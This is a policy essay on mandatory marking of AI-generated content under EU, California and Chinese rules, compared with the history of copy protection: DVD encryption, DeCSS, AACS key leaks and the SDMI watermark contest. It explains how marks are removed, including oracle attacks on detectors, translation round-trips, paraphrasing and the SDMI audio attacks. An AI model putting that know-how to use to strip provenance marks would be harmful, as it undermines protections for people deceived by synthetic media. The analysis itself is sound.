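# What the record of copy protection suggests about mandatory marking of AI outputs

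## Copy protection, AI provenance marks and the laws that now require marking

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the images, sound, video and text those systems produce, so that software can recognise the material as machine-made. Within days, people were circulating tools said to remove the marks. These provenance marks are machine-readable information, carried in or with an output, recording that an AI system made or altered it.

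People were adding technical controls to media, and others were removing them, long before generative AI. For decades, record companies, film studios and games publishers have built copy protection into their products to stop or limit copying. Legislatures supported them by banning circumvention, the legal term for defeating copy protection or supplying the tools to do it. Customers attacked the protections anyway, leaving a long public record of how technical controls fare when the law supports them and many users want to remove them.

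Film studios used copy protection to prevent copying, while AI marking laws allow copying but are meant to keep each copy identifiable as AI-generated. Despite this difference, some, but not all, of the failures of copy protection also apply to AI marking.

### Locks and marks

A lock prevents people from doing something, and the standard example is encryption on a film disc. The disc holds scrambled data and a licensed player contains the key. Without the key, nobody can watch the film or make a usable copy of it.

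A mark prevents nothing by itself. It can inform a reader, as a label does, or trigger a response in a device, as when a recorder detects a "do not copy" signal in a recording and stops. The second use works only if the manufacturer built the device to respond to the mark.

Copy protection fails because the customer has to be able to play what it protects. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people against a third. With a film disc, the intended recipient and the potential attacker are the same person, who has the disc, the player and, somewhere inside the player, the key. Given time, somebody skilled extracts the key or captures the film after the player has decrypted it. If neither works, a camera can record the picture from the screen and a microphone can record the sound from the loudspeaker, a weakness known as the analogue hole. Engineers describe the result as "break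 once, copy everywhere", because an unprotected copy plays for people who could never have broken the protection themselves.

Marks fail for a related reason. The attacker has the marked file, can alter it in any way, and can keep whichever version still looks right. The designer has much less freedom because a hidden mark must be too faint for people to notice, and an attacker can make equally faint changes without spoiling the picture. Designers make marks harder to remove by tying them to features that are difficult to disturb, but they must choose a design before the attacker responds to it.

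Marks also differ from copy protection in that a locked film is useless without its key, while an AI-generated picture still works without its mark. Someone who finds no mark on a picture therefore learns very little, because it may be a photograph, it may come from a generator that never marked it, or somebody may have removed the mark.

"Break once, copy everywhere" also applies differently to AI marks. Every buyer of a film gets the same film, so one unprotected copy can supply everyone. AI outputs are new each time, so the mark must be removed from each one separately, and people share the removal tool rather than a clean copy. The exception is the case lawmakers worry about most, a single deceptive picture that millions of people pass on, because removing its mark once is enough.

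### The two kinds of AI mark

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. In an image, software slightly changes many pixel values according to a secret pattern. In text, the signal is in the model's choice of words. At most points several next words would do, and a secret key makes some of them more likely to be chosen. No single pixel or word reveals the watermark. Detection relies on statistical evidence that builds up over the whole image or passage, so a watermark can survive some damage but needs a certain amount of content to work.

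Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. It might name the AI system and the time of creation, and it includes a digital signature that the provider makes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the provider signed the record and that neither the record nor the content it describes has changed since. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. The signature does not prevent someone from deleting the record, and a file stripped of its metadata looks like one that never had any. A screenshot also leaves the record out, and the person taking it may not know the record existed.

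Without the provider's private key, it is very hard to put valid-looking signed metadata on content the named system did not make, but removing the metadata takes no skill. A watermark is harder to remove, but its detection has an error rate, and it usually depends on the provider keeping a secret.

A detector is software that checks content for a watermark, usually with that secret key. Marks are useless without detectors, but every detector also helps attackers. Someone who can submit an image, see the result "marked", and resubmit slightly altered versions can search for the smallest change that makes the result "not marked". This is called an oracle attack, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key.

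How well a marking scheme works depends on who is using the system. An *ordinary user* makes no effort to keep or remove a mark and loses one only by accident, such as when cropping a picture or pasting text into an email. A *casual remover*, such as a student with an essay due, will use a ready-made removal tool but lacks the skill or budget to do more. A *determined evader* has a strong motive and will choose generators, tools and methods to avoid being marked. For example, a fraud ring running fake video calls may find it simplest to pick a generator that never marks its output. A marking scheme can therefore work well on ordinary users even if it has no effect on determined evaders.

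### The European duty

The main legal requirement is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, it requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, does not substantially alter the user's input, or is authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime.

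A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, free or paid, from inside or outside the Union. Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the systems, to disclose deepfakes visibly. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give more detail. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), it approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began, and left formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

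The guidelines define "technically feasible" in a way that is fairly generous to providers. A solution is feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, and providers don't have to use techniques that are undeveloped or not yet on the market. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. Providers do have to keep adapting as practice improves, and a small company cannot use its lack of resources as an excuse, since the test is objective. But if researchers publish an attack that defeats every watermark on the market, a provider using one of those watermarks can, it seems, remain within the law, at least until something better becomes available.

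The guidelines are stricter about detection. Marking outputs without giving people the means to detect the marks does not satisfy Article 50(2). The European Commission also wants standard detectors that anyone can implement and that ideally run on the user's own device. Running detectors locally is good for privacy and convenience, but it makes the oracle attack harder to prevent, because a provider can limit how often people query its server but not how often they query a program on their own laptops. Copy protection had the same problem with players, because the attacker had the device that was supposed to recognise the protection.

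The marking duty does not cover source code, single words, image captions or messages that pass only between machines. It does cover summaries and rewrites that change style, structure and meaning, but not AI translation, because the guidelines list it as a minor alteration. Translating a text into another language and back is a well-known way to weaken a text watermark, and on this reading a translation service used for that purpose has no duty to add its own mark.

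The Act also places no marking duty on online platforms that only pass content along, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks. The duty applies to AI systems rather than to the models they are built on. The law firm William Fry notes that systems under open-source licences remain fully subject to Article 50, while the Commission only encourages model makers to build marking into their models.

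Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose generative systems were on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before Article 50 took effect, granted this extension by adding Article 111(4) to the Act. The stated reason was to give providers time to adapt without disrupting the market. Until the December deadline, the duty applied only to new systems, and the best-known existing ones could lawfully go without marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

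### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 50(2) does not name a technique. Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, were given that job and drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a set of commitments that companies can sign. The final version came out on 10 June 2026, after three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's page of the same name. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. But the Commission has since found the Code adequate and plans to focus enforcement against signatories on whether they keep to it, so in practice the Code is the nearest thing to a specification.

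Measure 1.1 requires images, audio, video and "containerised" text (text inside a structured file such as a PDF or Word document) to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters reason that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements, at least for content that can spread online, and that one mark may survive when the other is lost. For example, the watermark may remain after a screenshot destroys the metadata. A provider may use a single technique if it can show that the technique performs at least as well as the two together. Keeping logs or fingerprints of outputs is optional and is not enough on its own.

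Free-form text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata, so the watermark is its only layer of marking. The Code requires a watermark only for text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 150 words of English.

An example with invented numbers shows why a threshold exists. Suppose a secret key favours half of the possible words at each step, and the marked model picks a favoured word 60% of the time. A human writer who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about 50% of the time. That share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens.

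| Length of text | Standard deviation of the share | How often human text reaches 60% by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 10 points | about one time in five |
| 200 tokens | 3.5 points | about three times in a thousand |
| 1,000 tokens | 1.6 points | less than once in a billion |

Real schemes differ in their details, but all of them detect longer texts more reliably. The detector is useless at 25 tokens and gives decent evidence about one passage at 200, though three false alarms per thousand is far too many for a school that checks every essay. Bontcheva and colleagues describe reliability at 200 tokens as basic and expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

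Many product reviews, social media posts and scam messages run to fewer than 150 words, and an AI system can write any of them as free-form text with no mark while its provider complies fully with the Code. For longer text, the Code lets providers restrict the watermark detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because weak results could mislead the public. An ordinary reader who is suspicious of an article may therefore have no detector to use. For images, audio and video that may reach the public, the detector must be open to the public and generally free.

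Measure 3.3 is the robustness test, and it has two parts of quite different strength. The first covers what the drafters call typical processing. Marks have to withstand:

- changes that leave the content in place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots or swapping one word for another
- changes that shift it around, such as cropping, rotation, a change of pitch, paraphrasing or translation there and back
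- the analogue hole, with printing and scanning, playing and re-recording sound, and filming a screen given as examples.

The analogue hole appears in a law-backed technical standard. Film studios could not close it with encryption, because a film must be decrypted before anyone can watch it, and the picture can then be re-recorded. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it has a chance of surviving the re-recording.

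Ordinary users perform most of these operations without thinking about marks. Paraphrasing is an exception, because few people paraphrase a long text by accident, and rewriting is an obvious method for a removal tool. As written, the Code therefore calls for text watermarks that also withstand casual attempts at removal. Existing text watermarks may not be able to do this, and the whole measure applies only "to the extent technically feasible".

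The second part covers deliberate attacks: removing a mark, copying it onto other content, modifying it, or regenerating the content so that the mark disappears. Signatories promise that their solutions are robust to typical processing, but for attacks they promise only to assess how resilient their solutions are, and they choose which threats count as plausible. The Code sets no minimum level of resilience, and providers test against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Signatories are to measure robustness by whether the detector can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent where the content came from. This measure works for forged or altered marks but suits removal poorly, because the detector has nothing to verify once a mark is completely gone.

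The drafters clearly knew about the oracle problem. They encourage rate limits on queries and require good security practice where uncontrolled access to a detector could compromise the marks. They probably could not have asked for much more, since the Act itself requires detection.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, takes effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty. A 2025 amendment delayed it from 1 January. The act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must put a "latent disclosure", a mark people do not perceive, into the images, video and audio their systems create. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of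 creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer users the option of a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The marking duty does not cover text. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as is technically feasible. The European requirement that marks be "robust" has the same limit, though California's wording sounds stricter. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

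China's marking rules took effect before the EU's, on 1 September 2025, and rely less on hidden signals. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. Providers must add an implicit label to the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The agencies encourage watermarks but do not require them. For content that might mislead the public, such as realistic synthetic voices and faces, providers must also add an explicit label that people can see or hear. Unlike the EU's Article 50, the measures also place duties on platforms. A platform must check uploaded files for the metadata and add a visible notice when it finds any. It must also flag content as suspected AI output when the metadata is missing but other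 traces remain. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it once the user has accepted responsibility for labelling. The provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months on its own systems, where the user cannot remove it.

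## Encryption on discs: DVD's CSS and Blu-ray's AACS

Film studios held back from digital discs until they had some protection against copying, because digital copies, unlike videotape copies, don't lose quality. In 1996 two electronics companies, Matsushita and Toshiba, offered the studios an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). The studios adopted it, and DVDs went on sale in early 1997. By the summer of 2000 hundreds of manufacturers held CSS licences, according to *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, the Southern District of New York's trial court opinion in the main lawsuit over the system.

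### How a player opened a disc

A DVD player of that period worked offline, so whatever it needed to unscramble a film had to be either on the disc, where any buyer could read it, or inside the player. If everything had been on the disc, anyone could have built a machine to play and copy the film. Every licensed player therefore had to contain a secret that its manufacturer promised to keep.

The secrets were numbers called keys. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, a short paper by a programmer who had never seen the official documents, set out how they fitted together:

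1. Each player held a small set of *player keys*.
2. Each disc had its own *disc key*. The disc stored 409 encrypted copies of it, one for each of 409 player keys, along with a check value.
3. The player decrypted the copy that matched its own key and tested the result against the check value. If the test failed, it tried its next key.
4. With the disc key, the player decrypted a *title key*.
5. With the title key and a few unencrypted bytes from each block of data, the player unscrambled the film block by block.

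Manufacturers paid no royalties for the licence, only a fee of one million yen (about $9,200) for each category of membership. The greater burden was a design restriction that barred licensed players from supplying digital output that people could use for copying.

CSS itself may not have prevented copying. Defence experts in the lawsuit testified that an exact copy of a scrambled disc, including its keys, would play like the original. The studios' experts mostly replied that licensed equipment was not allowed to make such a copy. CSS certainly controlled who could build a player and, through the licence, what that player would let its owner do.

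### Forty bits

A CSS key was 40 bits long, which allows 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible keys, already a small number for the computers of 1999. Stevenson had heard by email that other people had already recovered keys by trying every possibility. Stevenson attributed the key length to American export rules, which were meant to keep exported encryption breakable. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, saw no reason for the intelligence agencies to care about encrypted films, and also thought the algorithm was poor.

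That effort was unnecessary because CSS's encryption was weak. CSS scrambled data with a stream of pseudo-random bytes, made by adding the output of two small generators. Sixteen bits of the key set the starting point of one generator, and the remaining 24 set the other. Someone who guesses the 16 bits correctly can subtract that generator's output from the total and work out the other 24 directly. With six bytes of the stream known, Stevenson's attack took about 2^16 (65,536) steps.

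Recovering a disc key from the check value alone was harder, because CSS put keys through an extra round of scrambling. Stevenson reduced the search to 2^25 steps (about 34 million), one 32,768th of the full search. A home computer of the day (a 450 MHz Pentium III) finished it in under 18 seconds. At the same pace per step, the full search would have taken about a week.

Every disc carried a check value, so this attack could decrypt discs without a player key, and the manufacturers' promises of secrecy no longer protected anything. A better cipher would have prevented these attacks, but it would not have kept CSS secure, because the first famous break used keys taken from a player.

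### DeCSS

Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software player for Windows in late September 1999, about two and a half years after DVDs went on sale. They found the CSS algorithm and keys inside it. Johansen posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted a disc and saved the film as an ordinary file. The studios' expert later downloaded DeCSS in seconds and used it to decrypt a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes.

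Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system for which no licensed player existed. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, noted that others had questioned this account, but the Second Circuit read the record as supporting it in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Whatever his motive, the licensing scheme gave some programmers who could read machine code a reason to break the encryption, because they had no lawful way to play discs they had paid for on their own machines.

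In October somebody anonymously posted the CSS algorithm to a mailing list for Linux video developers. Stevenson (1999) told a cryptography list in *More on CSS* that he had published a first attack on it by 30 October, and his full analysis followed on 8 November. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites were offering DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites complied while others refused.

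In January 2000 the studios sued Eric Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 US law against circumvention tools. Corley published the hacker magazine *2600* and had posted DeCSS with an article about it. The court issued a preliminary injunction on 20 January, and Corley took the program down. But he kept a list of links to other sites that had it and urged more people to post it. By July the list had grown to nearly 500 entries.

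Kaplan's permanent injunction barred Corley and his company from posting DeCSS, supplying it in any other way, or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction on 28 November 2001. It accepted that computer code is a form of speech but held that the government could still restrict what the code does when someone runs it. The court acknowledged that any ruling would either impair some communication or tolerate some decryption.

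The injunction was effective against the people it named, and American businesses now knew they could expect to lose a similar case. But DeCSS remained on other people's servers. Kaplan knew this when he granted the injunction, and he hoped it would discourage others. More than a year later, the Second Circuit remarked that DeCSS was still widely available.

In the appeal, Corley argued that the law prevented people from making lawful use of film clips. The judges replied that such people could point a camera at the screen. The analogue hole, a weakness in copy protection, thus helped persuade the court that the law protecting the studios' encryption was not too harsh.

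### Sales after the break

The figures in the Digital Entertainment Group's *U.S. Home Entertainment Spending Hits $20 Billion* (2010) cover what American consumers spent on buying and renting films, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Videotape | DVD | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| 2002 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 19.0 |
| 2004 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 21.8 |
| 2006 | 0.4 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| 2009 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 20.0 |

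DVD spending rose eighteenfold in the seven years after DeCSS appeared. Much of that money had previously been spent on tapes, so the last column is the fairer measure, and it rose by 57% between 1999 and its peak in 2004. These totals don't show what the studios would have earned if CSS had remained unbroken, but they do rule out the idea that the market depended on unbroken encryption.

Copying was also hard work at first. After decrypting a film, the studios' expert had to compress it and match the sound to the picture, which took between 10 and 20 hours. Trading the result for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger in a chat room took about six more hours. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet, though an investigator for their trade association had downloaded between five and ten films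 that came from DVDs. Most households, meanwhile, had a cheap player that only played discs.

DVD spending fell after 2006. Recession, faster connections for file sharing and the growth of streaming are plausible causes, but annual totals can't show how much each contributed. Luminate's *Is DVD the New Vinyl?* (2026) puts American disc sales below $1 billion from 2024 on, as subscription streaming takes more of the market.

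### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers turned this sort of experience into a general argument. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They started from three premises:

- Some users will always get hold of any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
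- Users will copy a work if it is possible and interesting to do so.
- High-bandwidth channels connect users to one another.

If all three are true, the outcome is "break once, copy everywhere", and how fast copies travel matters much more than how strong the protection is. Biddle and colleagues described two extremes. Even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. But if people shared only within small, isolated groups, a scheme as weak as CSS would be highly effective, because each group would need its own expert to break it.

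The premise about availability has held up best. It requires only that one buyer among millions manages to copy a work, or that one copy leaks before it is encrypted, and this has happened with every film-disc system described here. The premise covers only widely distributed works; the paper explicitly excludes military, industrial and personal secrets.

The claim that users will copy whatever they can is much weaker. DeCSS made copying possible for anyone with a Windows computer, yet Americans spent more on DVDs every year until 2006. Even when copying is possible, the effort it takes can vary widely. The paper partly acknowledges this near its end, where it says that only people who are very determined or very sensitive to price would download a film they could rent for a few dollars.

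Bandwidth was still scarce when Biddle and colleagues wrote. Most people used modems with a top speed of 56 kilobits per second, at which a film compressed to 650 megabytes takes more than a day to download. A fast DSL line of 7 megabits per second would carry it in about 12 minutes. Once most homes had connections like that, the premise about bandwidth was true, but legal sellers could use the same connections. Biddle and colleagues foresaw this and advised businesses to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. They also thought that sellers would probably earn more from unprotected files than from protected ones. The film studios' experience has been different, or at least they chose differently. They kept encrypting both discs and streams, and continued to find customers.

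The argument is therefore strong evidence that copies will exist, but it says little about how many people will bother with them. For casual removal of AI marks, how many people bother is the more important question. A tool that strips one generator's watermark from any picture resembles what the paper calls a "break-once, break everywhere" attack, which works on every copy of the same system. The paper's main example of a system with this weakness was CSS, whose code was even printed on T-shirts. But a removal tool that takes ten hours per picture would leave most pictures marked, while a free one-click tool might not.

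Biddle and colleagues also wrote about watermarks directly. A bill before the US Congress would have led to compulsory detectors in consumer devices, which would look for a hidden mark and refuse to play unlicensed copies. The paper gives several reasons to expect failure:

- A device with a detector is less useful to its owner than one without, so people will buy it only if the law leaves them no choice.
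- The authors knew of no watermark that simple changes to the file could not strip or make unreadable.
- Detectors usually share a secret key with the software that adds the mark. Put that key in every device and somebody will extract it.
- On a computer, the owner can replace a detector written in software. A detector built into hardware would be hard to update after a break, and people expect to keep hardware for years.

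The commercial objection mostly does not apply to AI marks, because a detector that tells people whether a picture is synthetic is useful to its owner, who has no reason to remove it. The objection about keys still applies fully to any detector that needs a secret key and runs on the user's own device, which is where the European Commission would like detectors to run. The paper also anticipates the oracle attack.

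### AACS, a lock made for repair

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the successor to CSS, protected both high-definition disc formats released in 2006, Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD. It used a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, and the well-known breaks bypassed that cipher. The companies that designed AACS expected somebody to extract keys and planned for it with revocation, the system's main novelty.

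In principle the licensing body could have revoked a CSS player too, by leaving that player's copy of the disc key off future discs. But all players of a model shared the same key, so every honest owner of that model would have been unable to play new discs. After Stevenson's analysis, revocation also would not have stopped copying.

AACS could give each player its own set of *device keys*. Each disc carried a *media key block*, a table from which every player except the revoked ones could calculate the disc's media key. The media key and an identifier stored on the disc together unlocked the title keys, which unlocked the film. To exclude a few players among millions without listing all the others, the designers used a method that Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech had published in 2001. It arranges the players in a tree and encrypts the media key for whole branches with the revoked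 players cut out. Excluding *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries in the block, however many players remain, so excluding 1,000 takes at most 1,999.

Revocation requires knowing which player to revoke. AACS therefore included what cryptographers call traitor tracing, as Princeton CITP's *AACS* explains. Different players would decrypt slightly different versions of short passages in a film, so a pirated copy would show which player it came from.

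The weak point was again software on the customer's own computer. A player program has to hold its keys in memory while it runs, and the owner of the computer can look at the memory. The first year went as follows:

- **18 April 2006:** the first AACS films went on sale, on HD DVD.
- **26 December 2006:** a programmer calling themselves muslix64 published a program that decrypted HD DVDs for anyone who had the right title key.
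- **January 2007:** websites began to collect title keys, and unprotected high-definition films appeared on file-sharing networks.
- **By 13 February 2007:** someone using the name Arnezami had published a *processing key*, a number that players derive from their device keys on the way to the media key.
- **24 February and 3 March 2007:** users of Doom9, a video forum, posted a device key from the player program WinDVD and a private key from its competitor PowerDVD.
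- **16 April 2007:** AACS LA, the consortium that ran the system, announced that it had revoked the keys of both programs. Their makers supplied patches with new ones.
- **17 May 2007:** attackers opened the first discs with the new key block, five days before their official release date.
- **23 May 2007:** somebody published the new processing key in the comments on a blog post.

The February leak was far worse than the ones before it. Princeton CITP pointed out that, with title keys, someone skilled had to obtain each disc and publish its key before anyone else could copy that film. Arnezami's single number apparently opened all of AACS LA's early discs because of how AACS LA had chosen their keys.

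AACS LA tried to suppress the number with legal letters, and the result was worse than what the studios had seen with DeCSS. The number was easier to share than a program like DeCSS because it was only 16 bytes, short enough to type into a comment box. When Digg, a site where users shared and ranked links, removed posts containing it, users reposted it so many times that the company gave in and published the key itself. According to Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton blog where the next key would soon appear in the comments, Digg's motive had more to do with market share than principle.

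Revocation worked as designed. Discs pressed with the new block would not play on unpatched copies of WinDVD or PowerDVD. But AACS LA could not change discs already sold, and the leaked keys could still decrypt those. The tree was also not very precise here, because every honest user of the two programs had to install a patch to watch new films.

### What the repairs bought

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* reduced the contest to one quantity, the time that attackers need to extract keys from each new version of the player software. If that is only a few weeks, it argued, the authority gains little and would be nearly as well off giving up. The dates for the better-documented key blocks show how much the time varied:

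| Key block | First discs on sale | Opened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | none |
| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | about 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

The long gaps near the bottom probably overstate how long AACS protected those discs, because they end only when someone announced a key or a decrypted disc on a public forum. By then a company called SlySoft was selling AnyDVD HD, a program that removed the protection, and it kept its methods secret. Its customers may have been able to copy those discs well before the forum's users could.

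AACS LA originally planned to renew keys every 18 months, or about 548 days, according to the trade site CDRinfo. If attackers need *t* days to open each new block, a film released at a random point in that cycle has a *t*/548 probability of working protection on its first day. That is just under 1% if *t* is 5 days and 36% if it is 198 days. More frequent renewal raises the probability but requires more patches for people who have done nothing wrong.

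Repairs to AACS therefore protected some films for weeks or months, which is valuable if a disc sells mostly when it is new, but they never protected any film permanently. Customers did not seem to mind much either way. The Digital Entertainment Group reported that shipments of Blu-ray discs in the United States and Canada rose from 18 million in 2007 to 95 million in 2009, while attackers were opening one key block after another.

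An AI company whose watermark key leaks could also change keys for its future outputs. It would be worse off than the studios in one way, because outsiders could add the old mark to genuine photographs. The company would then have to stop trusting the mark on its earlier outputs or accept forgeries, unless it had kept the optional record of what it generated.

Blu-ray had a further layer, BD+, for studios that wanted it. A BD+ disc carries a small program that runs inside the player and can check the player for tampering. Since the program comes with the film, a studio can write a new one for each release, which attackers then have to study afresh. The first BD+ discs came out in October 2007, and by March 2008 SlySoft had a version of AnyDVD HD that copied them. SlySoft sold this software and had to keep updating it to handle later BD+ programs.

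Ultra HD Blu-ray, the higher-resolution format that arrived in 2016, uses a revised version of AACS. On computers, licensed playback relied on SGX, a feature of certain Intel processors that was meant to hide keys even from the computer's owner. Unprotected copies of Ultra HD films were nevertheless circulating by 2017, and AACS LA was still issuing new key blocks in 2022. Intel left SGX out of its consumer processors from 2021 on. People who bought a newer computer then had no licensed way to play their Ultra HD discs on it, while people with pirated copies were unaffected.

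## The music industry's watermark: the Secure Digital Music Initiative

CSS and AACS could not protect a film once somebody had decrypted it. The record companies were worse off, because they had never encrypted their CDs. By 1998 anyone with a computer could copy the songs off a disc, compress them as MP3s and send them to strangers. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the American labels, tried to keep the Rio, a portable MP3 player, off the market but failed to get a preliminary injunction. It then brought music and technology companies together on 15 December 1998 in the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) (Levy, 2000, *Method to Their Madness*).

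More than 100 companies joined the initiative at the start. CBS News' *Digital Music Protection Plan Fizzles* later counted about 200, each paying $20,000 a year. The initiative's executive director was Leonardo Chiariglione, an Italian engineer who had founded MPEG, the standards group that MP3 came out of.

The members were to agree on specifications, and each company would then decide whether to build devices that followed them. The main parts of the plan were a watermark in the music and a player that checked for it.

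### A mark that lasts and a mark that breaks

Chiariglione points out in *open content protection*, a memoir of the period, that people already owned billions of unprotected CDs. A player that refused unprotected music would not have played any of its owner's existing collection. SDMI therefore needed a way for players to tell new releases from old ones, and in October 1999 it chose a watermark from Verance, which later developed the Cinavia mark.

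This mark was *robust*, meaning it was meant to survive compression, conversion to analogue sound and back, and a little added noise. It indicated only that the song was new. SDMI also wanted a second technology, probably a *fragile* mark, which compression destroys. If a new song lacked the fragile mark, somebody had compressed it, presumably into an MP3, without the label's permission.

| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Meaning | Player's response |
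|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Old music | Plays |
| Present | Intact | New music, not compressed | Plays |
| Present | Destroyed | New music, compressed without permission | Refuses |

A pirate could get around this by removing the robust mark, which made a new song look old, or by repairing the fragile mark, which made a compressed song look untouched. SDMI could not block the first method by refusing all unmarked music, because those billions of CDs had no mark. Anyone who checks pictures for an AI mark has much the same problem.

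Screening for compression made sense in 1999, because a four-minute CD track took about 100 minutes to send over a 56-kilobit modem, but only about nine as a typical MP3. The fragile mark would have lost its value as connections got faster, because people could then have swapped uncompressed tracks with both marks intact.

### Three weeks in the autumn of 2000

SDMI asked companies to propose second-stage technologies in February 2000. On 6 September Chiariglione published an open letter inviting the public to break the candidates, with a prize of $10,000 for each. Some prominent hackers called for a boycott, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Evaluating Hundreds of Submitted Hacks*, but SDMI received 447 entries.

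The contest ran from 15 September to 8 October and covered six technologies, labelled A to F, four of which were watermarks. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, gives the fullest account. The team came from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox and included the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten. According to the paper, entrants received three two-minute clips for each watermark: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. They had to produce a version of the third clip that sounded the same and had no detectable mark. SDMI gave them no description of the marks and no software for adding or detecting them, but they could submit files to an online "oracle", which reported whether the attempt had succeeded.

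The team defeated all four watermarks, and the oracle confirmed each success:

| Technology | What the team found | How they defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pairs of very short echoes, mainly between 8 and 16 kHz | Measured the change between the first two clips and reversed it in the third |
| B | Narrow gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz | Filled the gaps with random values |
| C | Short bursts near 1,350 Hz | Shifted the pitch by about a quartertone, or filtered out that band |
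| F | No description of the mark | Stretched and squeezed the timing by up to 0.6 milliseconds |

The attack on A needed hardly any understanding of the scheme. For each short stretch of music, the team divided the frequency spectrum of the marked version by that of the unmarked version. The result was the change made by the marking. Dividing the third clip's spectrum by this result undid the same change, even though the clip was a different song.

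The team worked out how A functioned only after this. Once they suspected rapidly changing echoes, they searched the patent records and found what looked like the same scheme in a patent belonging to a company that had since become part of Verance. SDMI had kept the design from entrants even though a public patent described it. The patent also indicated that the echoes probably changed in distinct steps, which helped the team measure them. The delays were roughly multiples of a quarter of a millisecond, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 steps, or about a third of a second.

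The attack on Technology F came out of the work on Technology A, which slightly distorted the timing of the music. The team had written code to undo that distortion, and the same kind of code defeated F.

The other two technologies, D and E, were meant to stop people from making mix CDs. D added a barely audible track to each disc. The team found that the track held only 16 bits of information, so there were at most 65,536 versions of it, which would all have fitted on one CD. The team could not finish the analysis because the oracle for D rejected even SDMI's own correct examples and nobody repaired it. SDMI supplied no music for E, and the team did not analyze it.

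Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, passed on a notice from a second team that, like Princeton's, had defeated all four watermarks.

### How SDMI disputed the result

In October 2000 SDMI insiders told the online magazine Salon that entrants had broken all six technologies. SDMI replied that it did not yet know whether they had, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000). Stereophile's *Claims and Counterclaims in SDMI Hack Challenge* reported that Verance's chairman, David Leibowitz, denied the Princeton team's claim.

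Passing the oracle test was only the first stage. The attack also had to work on three songs, a panel had to find the altered music good enough to listen to, and the entrant had to submit technical documentation. Salon's *SDMI* (2000) reported the results that November. One of the four watermarks had already dropped out, and attacks on the other three had all passed the oracle test. Verance's watermark survived because the panel rejected the altered sound by two votes to one, and Blue Spike's survived because the attacks failed on one or two of the three songs.

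HITS Daily Double reported that SDMI eventually paid two entrants $5,000 each for defeating the same technology out of five. Chiariglione writes in his memoir that two technologies were broken.

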